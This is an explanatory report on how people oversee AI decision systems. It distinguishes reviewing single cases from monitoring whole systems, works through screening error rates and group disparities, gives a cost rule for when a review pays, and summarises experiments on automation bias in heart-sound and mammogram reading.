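# Active and passive human oversight of AI decisions: reviewing single cases, monitoring whole systems, and measuring disparities

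## What active and passive oversight mean

Computer systems now make, or all but make, many decisions about individual people. They estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, check claims for social benefits, rank job candidates and mark suspicious areas on medical scans. Many of these systems use machine learning. Engineers train a model on past cases, and the model then gives a score or a yes/no answer for each new case. Some of the answers are wrong, and the errors can affect some groups of people more often than others. Human oversight means that people watch a system while it is in use and step in when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems.

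A person who steps in may change a single result or the system itself. A hospital might use an AI system to read screening mammograms, the breast X-rays on which radiologists look for early cancer. A radiologist sees that the system has marked a harmless cyst on one woman's images and removes the mark before anyone calls her back for tests. Separately, a quality team reviewing last quarter's figures finds that the system has flagged far more healthy women since the hospital bought a new scanner, so it raises the score at which the system flags an image. The radiologist's correction changes only one woman's result. The team's adjustment will change the results of many future patients, but it does nothing for the women the hospital has already called back unnecessarily.

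The radiologist's work is *active oversight*, in which a person reviews an individual decision and can change it before it takes effect. The quality team's work is *passive oversight*, or system-level monitoring, in which people follow a system's performance over many decisions and intervene in the system rather than in individual cases. A *reviewer* is a person who checks individual AI outputs, and an *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the AI's output.

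Active and passive oversight differ in what a person can change, not in how hard she works. The word "passive" poorly describes some passive oversight. A team that suspends a system across a whole hospital has taken action, and it is passive only in relation to the single patient, about whom it does nothing.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician is not enough for meaningful oversight. The clinician also needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Some of this was missing in Poland's employment service, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the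 algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An adviser who was forbidden to override the algorithm could look at individual cases but not change them, so she was not exercising active oversight as defined above.

### Loops, gates and layers

Most of the literature uses other terms, and the most common ones describe a person's position relative to a loop. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give the usual set in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In-the-loop approval is active oversight and over-the-loop review is passive, but a person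 on the loop could be doing either. For example, a bank employee who watches a queue of fraud alerts oversees actively if she can stop a payment before the money leaves, and passively if she can only report that last night's alerts were poor and ask for a new threshold.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, want to distinguish human roles by their causal function instead of their position relative to a loop. If a process cannot produce a decision without a human contribution, the human is a "gate", and Baum and Laux keep the term "in the loop" for this case. If the process produces decisions by default and a human can prevent or modify them from outside, the human is a "switch" and is on the loop. The two roles are adjacent on an older scale of automation levels: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.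 The scale treats this step as one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux hold that the human's role changes in kind. When the reviewer is away, cases pile up in a process with a gate but go out unreviewed in a process with a switch.

A switch can also operate at different times. In *synchronous* correction, a person watches the system run and can intervene immediately. In *asynchronous* correction, a person periodically reviews logs or audits and changes how the system will behave in future. In *anticipatory* correction, a person sets limits before the system acts and revises them based on how it behaved. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake. Nobody can intervene during the braking, but someone can adjust the distance at which it triggers. If nobody can revise a limit while the system is in service, they count setting it as plain design.

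Active oversight therefore includes the gate and the synchronous switch, since only these let a person change the decision at hand. Asynchronous and anticipatory correction are passive oversight because they act on the process that produces decisions. The distinction depends on whether a person can act before the decision takes effect, not on how much time has passed. Suppose a radiologist reads a week's results on Friday and the letters to patients go out on Monday. Baum and Laux would call this synchronous with latency, because she can still change each result before it takes effect. If she reads the results on Tuesday instead, she can no longer do that.

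This grouping differs in one respect from that of Baum and Laux, who reserve "human oversight" for the switch. They argue that a person whose approval the process needs is part of that process, and may lose the critical distance an overseer should have. They allow that the same person may hold both positions, and recommend that someone structurally independent then review the aggregate patterns. Their worry is fair, but it concerns how well such a person will judge, not what she can change. This report therefore counts a required approval as active oversight, even when carelessness makes it bad oversight.

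Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) come closest to the active/passive division in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as deliberate activity that mitigates the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divide it into monitoring and intervening. People do both in at least three layers. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. In the *systemic* layer, a system designer watches for a decline in performance over many cases and eventually retrains the model. In the *compliance* layer, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. Real-time oversight is active, and systemic oversight is passive. Compliance oversight is also passive in this example, because the officer demands a change to the model and leaves past reports unchanged.

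The layers are roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who overrides the system and then reports that it keeps making the same mistake has acted on one patient's case and also provided information for systemic oversight. The classification doesn't depend on whether people look at every case. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples. A radiologist who checks one scan in twenty before release is actively overseeing the scans she checks, but she isn't overseeing the rest.

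Whether an AI system is under active oversight depends on which of its decisions one means. In the head-scan example that Gaube and colleagues work through, the system looks for bleeding in the brain and moves suspicious scans up the radiologists' worklist. A radiologist interprets every scan and signs every report, so the diagnosis is under active oversight, but the order of the worklist may not be. If the system misses a bleed and the scan stays near the bottom, the patient waits hours longer for a diagnosis, even if the radiologist then reads the scan correctly.

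The question is harder for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Darapaneni and colleagues consider it impossible for people to approve every action an agent takes. They want to require approval for certain classes of action and keep a record that people can review. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as the key practices for agents. An intervention would count as active oversight, as defined here, only if it reached an action before the action took effect.

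Some authors would not call passive oversight "oversight", or would at least rank it second. The EDPS defines human oversight as the "active involvement" of at least one operator, and concentrates on the period in which the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. It regards this as the most consequential stage, which is true for the person the decision concerns. But the same briefing quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge thought that the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer follows its rules, and so can only monitor its decisions "at some meta level" and judge whether they are acceptable. This problem is less severe in screening, where a radiologist can read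 the same scan, but it returns with any system whose answer the reviewer cannot reach independently.

### Other uses of the word "passive"

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, already use the terms "active oversight" and "passive oversight", but they distinguish the two mainly by when people are involved. Their active oversight involves people in real time, though it also includes tests in which people try to make a system fail before its release. Their passive oversight includes alarms that summon a person when something unusual happens, as well as appeals against automated decisions.

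Under the definitions used here, an alarm that lets someone stop an unusual decision before it takes effect is active oversight, even if it rings only twice a year. Testing before release is neither active nor passive oversight, because the system is not yet deciding anything. An appeal is harder to classify because it changes a single decision, but only after that decision has taken effect, and it does not change the system. It is best to call an appeal a remedy and keep it separate from both forms of oversight, though a monitoring team can learn a lot from successful appeals.

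A more confusing use of "passive" describes a state of mind. Gaube and colleagues write of "prolonged periods of passive monitoring", in which a person watches for a long time with little to do, a task people are bad at. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers who work with automation, distinguishes active from passive monitoring by the same person at the same desk. The signallers monitored actively more often between interventions and passively in quiet spells. Neither use describes passive oversight in the sense used here. A signaller who can stop a train's next move is an active overseer even when she is barely paying attention, although her oversight may then fail.

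### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Passive oversight runs on figures, and the basic ones come from simple counting. Suppose that a programme screens 100,000 people for a disease which 600 of them have, and that an AI system gives each person a yes or a no. "Yes" means that the system flags the person for further tests. There are four possible outcomes:

| | System flags the person | System clears the person | Total |
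|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has the disease | 480 true positives | 120 false negatives | 600 |
| Does not have it | 1,491 false positives | 97,909 true negatives | 99,400 |
| Total | 1,971 | 98,029 | 100,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags (480 of 600, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the disease whom it flags (1,491 of 99,400, or 1.5%). Some authors prefer *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly clears (98.5%). The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease (480 of 1,971, or about 24%), so about three in four flagged people don't have it.

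That last figure often surprises newcomers, since the system has a false-positive rate of only 1.5%. But healthy people outnumber sick ones by about 166 to 1, so even a small fraction of the healthy is a large number of people. If 6,000 of the 100,000 had the disease and both error rates stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be about 77%, even though the system itself would be no better. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The system in the table correctly classifies 98.4% of people, while one that cleared everybody would correctly classify 99.4% and find no disease.

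The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) classes sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values as measures of a model's statistical performance, which it considers a necessary but not sufficient part of monitoring. Calculating them requires a *reference standard*, the best available finding of whether each patient had the disease. This may be a biopsy for a flagged patient, while a cleared patient may have to be followed for a year or more to see whether the disease appears. The figures are therefore not available on the day of the screen, when a reviewer has to decide.

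### One average, two groups

The healthy people belong to two groups. The larger has 89,460 people, nine tenths of the total, and the system flags 1.3% of them, or 1,163. The smaller has 9,940 people, and the system flags 3.3% of them, or 328. The false alarms still add up to 1,491 and the overall rate is still 1.5%, but a healthy member of the smaller group is about two and a half times as likely to get the alarming letter.

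A reviewer who sees flagged cases one at a time could not reliably tell that false-positive rates differ between groups. Each false alarm looks ordinary, such as a fold of tissue or an old scar, and she may correct every one she sees. If she handles a hundredth of the programme's flags, she will see about fifteen false alarms, about three of them from the smaller group. If the rates were equal, one or two would come from that group. Nobody could detect so small a difference from memory, and chance could produce the same numbers in a given week. More fundamentally, calculating a false-positive rate requires the number of healthy people in each group, and the system cleared nearly all of them. Reviewers who see only flagged cases therefore lack the data to calculate the rates.

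The gap therefore shows only in aggregate data that someone has broken down by group. In their head-scan example, Gaube and colleagues assign the systemic layer to risks that single cases do not reveal, such as systematic bias against certain patients. Outside medicine, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models surveillance systems that check people against a growing number of attributes. A group with an exposure rate of 0.020 reaches the critical level of false alerts at 350 attributes, while a group with a rate of 0.005 reaches it at 1,400. Between those two points, a single reliability figure for the whole population would not show that the system had already failed the first group.

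Reviewing single cases can protect patients whom monitoring cannot. Even if every figure in the table were what the programme's managers hoped for, with the same rates in every group, 120 people with the disease would still get a letter telling them that all is well. A monitoring team may eventually learn that there were about 120 of them. It may even improve the system, so that sensitivity rises to 85% and the next 100,000 screens find 30 more cases. That would be too late for a patient whose scan the system misread this morning. Someone would have had to look at that scan today, before the letter went out, even though the system had not flagged it.

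## How a person intervenes in a single decision

Whether anyone looks at that misread scan in time depends on how the programme arranges its reviews. The five main arrangements differ most in which errors a person has the chance to see.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees, and when | If the reviewer does nothing | Errors that can reach a person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Every output, before it takes effect | The case waits | All | A check of every case |
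| Two independent readings | Every case, without the AI's answer; an arbiter then sees the disagreements | The case waits | All, but the arbiter never sees an error that both readings share | A full reading of every case, plus arbitration |
| AI sorting | Only the cases that the AI selects, before they take effect | Selected cases wait and the rest go ahead | Errors in the selected cases | Depends on the share selected |
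| Veto window | Any output, for a limited period | The output takes effect | Errors she gets to before the window closes | Whatever checking the staff can fit in; every output waits for the window to close |
| Review on appeal | A contested decision, after it has taken effect | The decision stands | Errors that somebody notices and contests | Few cases, but a long look at each |

In healthcare, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend sign-off, according to BMJ Future Health (2026), but it takes a lot of time. Even at one minute a case, checking all 100,000 people in the screening example would take almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. Managers can also see a backlog of unsigned cases but cannot tell a careless signature from a careful one, so a reviewer who falls behind will be tempted to sign without checking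 properly. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the reviewer had real authority over the decision.

In a system of two independent readings, a clinician reads the scan without knowing what the AI concluded, and if the two disagree, a third person decides. Knowing the AI's conclusion could bias the clinician's reading. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then pays more attention to whatever fits it. In the screening example, the AI misses 120 people with the disease. If the clinician also finds 80% of cases, and her misses are unrelated to the AI's, she will catch 96 of the 120 and send them to arbitration, and both will miss the other 24. The real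 number missed would probably be higher, because a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see and the arbiter will sometimes side with the wrong reading.

AI sorting saves the most time before a decision takes effect. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyses a version in which the system estimates the probability that a case is positive. It accepts cases above an upper threshold as positive, dismisses those below a lower threshold, and leaves the band between them to people. A wider band gives people more work but leaves fewer errors unseen. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a similar design for prostate scans, in which the system rules out disease on some scans and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. For AI agents, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists triggers that halt the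 agent and call a person, such as low confidence, sensitive data or an action that nobody can undo. Unlike a trigger based on low confidence, one based on the kind of action stops an agent that is confident but wrong.

With a veto window, a decision takes effect after a set time unless a person stops it. Suppose that a lender's system makes 200 decisions a day, each taking effect after 24 hours, and that an employee needs three minutes to check one. In an eight-hour day she can check 160. The other 40 take effect unchecked, and nobody can tell from the outcome which decisions she accepted and which she never saw. Baum and Laux point out that a person who watches and deliberately does not intervene makes no causal difference to the output but is still useful, because she would have stopped a bad decision. This is true only for the decisions she checked, so the lender needs to record which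 ones she checked.

Review on appeal is active oversight only if the organisation suspends the decision while someone reconsiders it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to human intervention. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR* places this intervention at the final stage, where a person can confirm or change the result. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should also be able to question an AI-based recommendation and obtain human review, which could still change the decision if it happened before treatment. But appeals depend on the affected person noticing that something is wrong. Someone whom a lender wrongly refuses may well complain, but a patient whom a screening system wrongly clears has no reason to appeal, because she has been told she is healthy.

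### Reviewing only flagged cases

Many programmes would like to use the simplest form of AI sorting, in which a person checks only the cases the system flags. In the screening example, the system flags 1,971 people, of whom 1,491 are healthy. A perfect reviewer would remove all 1,491 false alarms, raising the positive predictive value from 24% to 100%. Sensitivity would stay at 80%, because the 120 people with the disease whom the system missed are among the 98,029 whose scans the reviewer never opens. A real reviewer will lower sensitivity by wrongly dismissing some true positives. If she dismisses 5% of the 480, she misses another 24 people with the disease, and sensitivity falls to 76%.

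She can still help find more disease indirectly. If she reliably removes false alarms, the programme can lower the score at which the system flags a scan, and she will then see some of the 120. Otherwise someone has to read scans that the system has cleared. Only about one in 817 of those comes from a person with the disease, so finding cases by reading scans at random is slow.

The same limit appears in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), which simulates checks that US states could make before paying food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). States will have to pay part of the benefit costs if their payment errors reach 6% of the money they issue. In the simulation, an AI tool reads each case file and flags discrepancies for an experienced member of staff. The tool could catch a wage that a caseworker had mistyped from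 a payslip, but not a second job that the applicant never mentioned.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that began at or above 6%, checking AI flags alone brought 19 below that level. When reviewers also searched unflagged cases, starting with those that a statistical model rated riskiest, 26 fell below 6%. The exception was the District of Columbia, which needed to remove 57% of its error dollars but removed 55%, partly because reviewers who had checked a flag did not search the rest of that case and so could miss other errors in it.

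These results come from assumptions rather than a working tool. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of an unflagged case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Depending on which errors the AI could detect, the flags-only result ranged from 14 to 27 jurisdictions, while the combined result ranged only from 25 to 27. This is a good argument for checking some unflagged cases when nobody yet knows what the tool will miss.

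### When a review is worth its cost

No organisation can review every case, so it needs a way to choose which ones to check. Suppose the AI's output in a case is wrong with probability *p*, and an error causes a loss *L*. If nobody checks the output, the expected loss (the average over many such cases) is *pL*.

A review costs *c*. The reviewer corrects a wrong output with probability *k*, so the expected cost of the errors that remain is *p*(1 − *k*)*L*. But she also changes some outputs that were right. If she spoils a correct output with probability *s*, at a cost of *D*, that adds (1 − *p*)*sD*. Review is cheaper than release when

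*pL* > *c* + *p*(1 − *k*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*sD*

and subtracting *p*(1 − *k*)*L* from both sides gives the rule:

***pkL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*sD***

A case is worth reviewing when the expected harm that review would prevent is greater than the cost of the review plus the expected harm from wrongly changing a correct output. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, times the harm the error would cause.

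In an invented example, a reviewer corrects half of the errors she sees. An error costs £10,000 and a review costs £20. She also wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs, at a cost of £2,000 each. For a case with a 2% risk of error, the expected benefit of review is 0.02 × 0.5 × £10,000, or £100. The expected cost is £20 plus 0.98 × 0.01 × £2,000, or £39.60, so the review is worthwhile. At a 0.5% risk, the benefit falls to £25 and the cost is £39.90, so the output should be released without review. The break-even risk is about 0.8%.

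The reviewer's own mistakes account for about half of the cost of each review. If the programme left them out of the calculation, the break-even would be 0.4%, and it would send her the 0.5% cases and do more harm than good. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but uses a single figure for the errors left after review. This is simpler but does not separate errors the reviewer missed from errors she added.

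The seriousness of an error also depends on whether it is a missed danger or a false alarm. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. They assumed, for illustration, that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a person should then review a "safe" prediction when its risk of error exceeds 1%, but a "dangerous" prediction only when its risk exceeds 33%, so the two predictions need different confidence thresholds.

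The rule is easier to apply when someone supplies the numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed another AI's drafts. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so a full check saved time on average once the chance of an error passed the break-even point of 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the AI reviewer nearly always checked either nothing or everything, and switched between the two near the break-even point. It underused partial checks, but this lost it little time. A hospital has to find the numbers itself, and most are hard to find.

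*The chance that the AI is wrong.* A model's stated confidence may be badly calibrated. For example, outputs it rates 99% certain may be right only 95% of the time. Yu and colleagues built a separate estimator of the river model's errors. It ranked risky days slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but using it resulted in a higher burden, 0.567 review units a day against 0.416. The estimator had to identify risks of around 1% after training on 1,195 days, and the model had been wrong on about a hundred of them. It sent 44% of days to review, while the simpler rule sent 31%. When the researchers moved the system to ten other river stations, its check for unfamiliar data flagged every day.

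*The chance that the reviewer corrects an error* should be measured on the cases she receives, not averaged over all cases, because those cases are difficult for the AI and may be difficult for her too. Yu and colleagues show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their river data, she would have to be correct on about 93% of them. Results vary a good deal across experiments that measure how often reviewers catch errors.

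A reviewer may replace a correct output with a wrong one. An organisation can learn how likely this is only by going back to overrides and finding out who was right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists this chance among the things to measure, along with review time and the share of machine errors that reviewers let through.

*The cost of an error.* It isn't clear what a missed cancer costs in pounds, or whether the hospital should count only what it pays itself. The same paper advises using money only where evidence supports the estimates, and otherwise sorting errors into classes of severity. A hospital can still use the rule to calculate how much a miss must cost to justify a review. In the screening example, the average cleared scan has a 0.12% chance of being a miss. With the other figures as above, reading every cleared scan pays only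 if a miss costs more than about £65,000. A programme that declines to read them has implicitly put the cost below that.

### What a reviewer needs in order to intervene

The rule represents the reviewer as a single probability, *k*. Sterz and colleagues ask what would make *k* high, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she has *causal power*, *epistemic access*, *self-control* and *fitting intentions*.

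Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office that ignores objections by default. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and tell which action would reduce it. Self-control means she can decide on an action and carry it out. An exhausted reviewer may lack it, and so may an alert one whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the other three and use them to override the high rankings of applicants of colour.

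On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. It follows that a hospital can't fairly hold a reviewer responsible for what she misses if it gives her ten seconds a case or hides the information she needs, though it may still do so. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* compares two bodies of evidence. In the first, on AI drafting, professionals remained responsible for the final clinical record after the drafting was automated. In the second, on sending newborn babies home from hospital, the relevant knowledge was spread across bedside observation, families, several professions and the records. Together, they suggest that a professional's duty to check a record can exceed her means of checking it.

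The four conditions in van de Sande and colleagues' commentary, as Duke Health summarises them, largely overlap with those of Sterz and colleagues. Knowledge is close to epistemic access, and authority and the practical ability to intervene both belong to causal power. The fourth condition is time. Sterz and colleagues don't list it separately, but they say that time pressure can undermine a reviewer's knowledge and, if she has only a split second to override, her power as well. A practical advantage of the commentary's conditions is that a hospital can arrange all four before the first patient arrives. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to do this at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, rather than rely on individual vigilance. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that institutions specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and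 authority, and how they document it.

Working conditions can also give a reviewer who has enough knowledge and authority a motive not to intervene. Sterz and colleagues note that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass because she fears she could not justify changing it. They also describe a personnel manager who must both prevent unfair treatment and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason not to find unfairness. Asking reviewers to give a reason for accepting a high-risk output, as well as for overriding one, would at least make the two choices equal work.

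### Tools and workload

Reviewers also slip into redoing the AI's work instead of overseeing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most still started to grade every answer themselves, and afterwards judged this inefficient and frustrating.

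In the workshops that followed, participants wanted to understand their own role and the AI's strengths and weaknesses, to contribute something meaningful, and to talk to other overseers. They designed screens that grouped unusual answers, filtered for students just below the pass mark, and showed how confident the AI was. Some left out the "accept" button so that overseers would stop regrading each test. A mark would then stand unless someone objected, instead of needing sign-off. Others replaced the option to change a mark directly with an option to ask the AI to mark the test again. This may make the overseer's role clearer, but she loses some causal power because the AI may repeat its mistake.

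Letting overseers choose their own cases has a drawback too. One participant concentrated on tests with full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more. If most people prefer the second task, marks that are too generous will go unchecked.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. This was passive oversight, because the tutors read the conversations after they had ended, but the daily work was much like a reviewer's. The tutors found it repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". After two months the researchers added new features, and the tutors liked a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing odd ones with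 colleagues. They remained unsure whether their comments made any difference, understandably, since the researchers had used the comments to change the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for this when an overseer's interventions don't affect the system's behaviour. Both studies are small, and they recorded what overseers felt and wanted, not how many errors they caught.

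No interface will help much if reviewers have too many cases. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts as they arrive. Other things being equal, the average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use, so the wait is almost five times as long at 95% of capacity as at 80%. Errors the team misses can come back as complaints and corrections, which join the same queue.

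When the queue is long, time spent on one case delays the others, so a review costs more than the reviewer's pay. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the rational response is to check fewer outputs, and less thoroughly. In the worked example, if delay adds £30 to the £20 cost of a review, the break-even risk rises from 0.8% to 1.4%. A case with a 1.2% risk would then get a review on a quiet day but not on a busy one, although the danger to the patient is the same.

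An organisation can guard against this by setting its limits beforehand. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a maximum rate for each kind of critical error and a maximum share of cases that the reviewers can handle. The organisation then looks for a confidence threshold that meets both limits. If none does, the system does not qualify to act without review, and the organisation must not relax the threshold after seeing the test results.

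## How well reviewers catch AI errors

An organisation has to estimate *k*, the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, to set such limits sensibly. Researchers usually measure this by giving people an AI system with known errors and counting how many they correct. Most of the experiments are small and use AI systems that are wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the exact percentages do not apply in practice, but in nearly all the experiments reviewers let through a large share of the errors.

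### Doctors and a failing AI system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's advice. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors, although the paper calls them physicians. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then set its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the fourth. Each of the last ten sounds also came with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

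Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call making people answer first *cognitive forcing*, because it makes them think about a case before the advice can influence them.

Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The sounds were not getting harder, since participants who judged them before seeing the AI's answer showed no significant decline in their unaided answers. In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so participants were right only when they disagreed with it. Their 58% accuracy therefore directly measures *k*, the share of AI errors they corrected. They accepted the other 42%, although anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing every answer.

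Afterwards, only six of the 48 people (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Their confidence in their own first answers had fallen faster than their trust in the AI, though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who keep disagreeing with a system they believe to be 96% accurate may well conclude that they are the ones making mistakes. If this is right, a programme should keep the reviewer's first answer instead of inviting her to revise it. In the arrangement with two independent readings,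 an arbiter would have seen that answer.

The experiment has limits. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. The system collapsed faster and more completely than most real systems would, and the blocks always came in the same order, which may have affected the results. The researchers also can't tell whether the wrong answers or the mismatched pictures had more effect on the results in the last block. A real clinic also adds fatigue and time pressure, which probably make errors harder to catch.

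Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person would unaided. In the first block, participants scored 81% with a system that would have scored 90% by itself, so they did not meet the first standard. Missing the AI's one error would still have left them at 90%, so they must have rejected some of its right answers. They rejected about 9.5% of them if they corrected none of the AI's errors, and about 16% if they corrected 58%, as in the last block. Both rates are far above the 1% assumed in the earlier cost example. At 10%, the break-even risk in that example would rise from 0.8% to 4.2%, and far fewer cases would be worth reviewing.

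In the other three blocks, participants did better than the AI but worse than unaided people. A hospital would therefore do better to let the system decide alone under the first block's conditions, and to switch it off under those of the other three. To choose, it needs to know how reliable the system currently is, which the people using the system mostly couldn't tell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to find out because they can follow many cases at once.

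### Automation bias in reading scans

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. A person may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

The clearest estimate of automation bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them suggested grades that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every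 level of experience gave the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

The review cautions against applying these figures to practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. Dratsch and colleagues also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, so the gap includes both the help readers got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

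*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compares how well readers detect cancer with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it, a fall from ten cancers to five or six. If the same rates applied to the 120 people whom the AI missed in the screening example, readers who checked every scan would find about 85 of them without AI and 47 with it. The test set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does, so the drop in ordinary screening could be quite different.

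The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 scans of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, readers cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal scan with three such marks, with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this scan without AI, and two did with it. A low score beside a mark may reassure readers who would otherwise have worried.

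Eye-tracking only partly explains the missed cancers. On those scans, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane takes this as evidence that readers searched less. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why, with AI, they missed almost half the cancers they had found unaided. They may also have looked at some tumours and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

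Pesapane also led an experiment in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade first, they followed the wrong grade in 36% of the altered cases. When they graded the mammogram first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 34%. As with the heart sounds, judging first gave little or no protection.

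The two rates fell to 18% and 17% when the radiologists also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. They read the same scans in three rounds, at least a month apart, and had the heatmaps in the last round, so some of this improvement may have come from practice.

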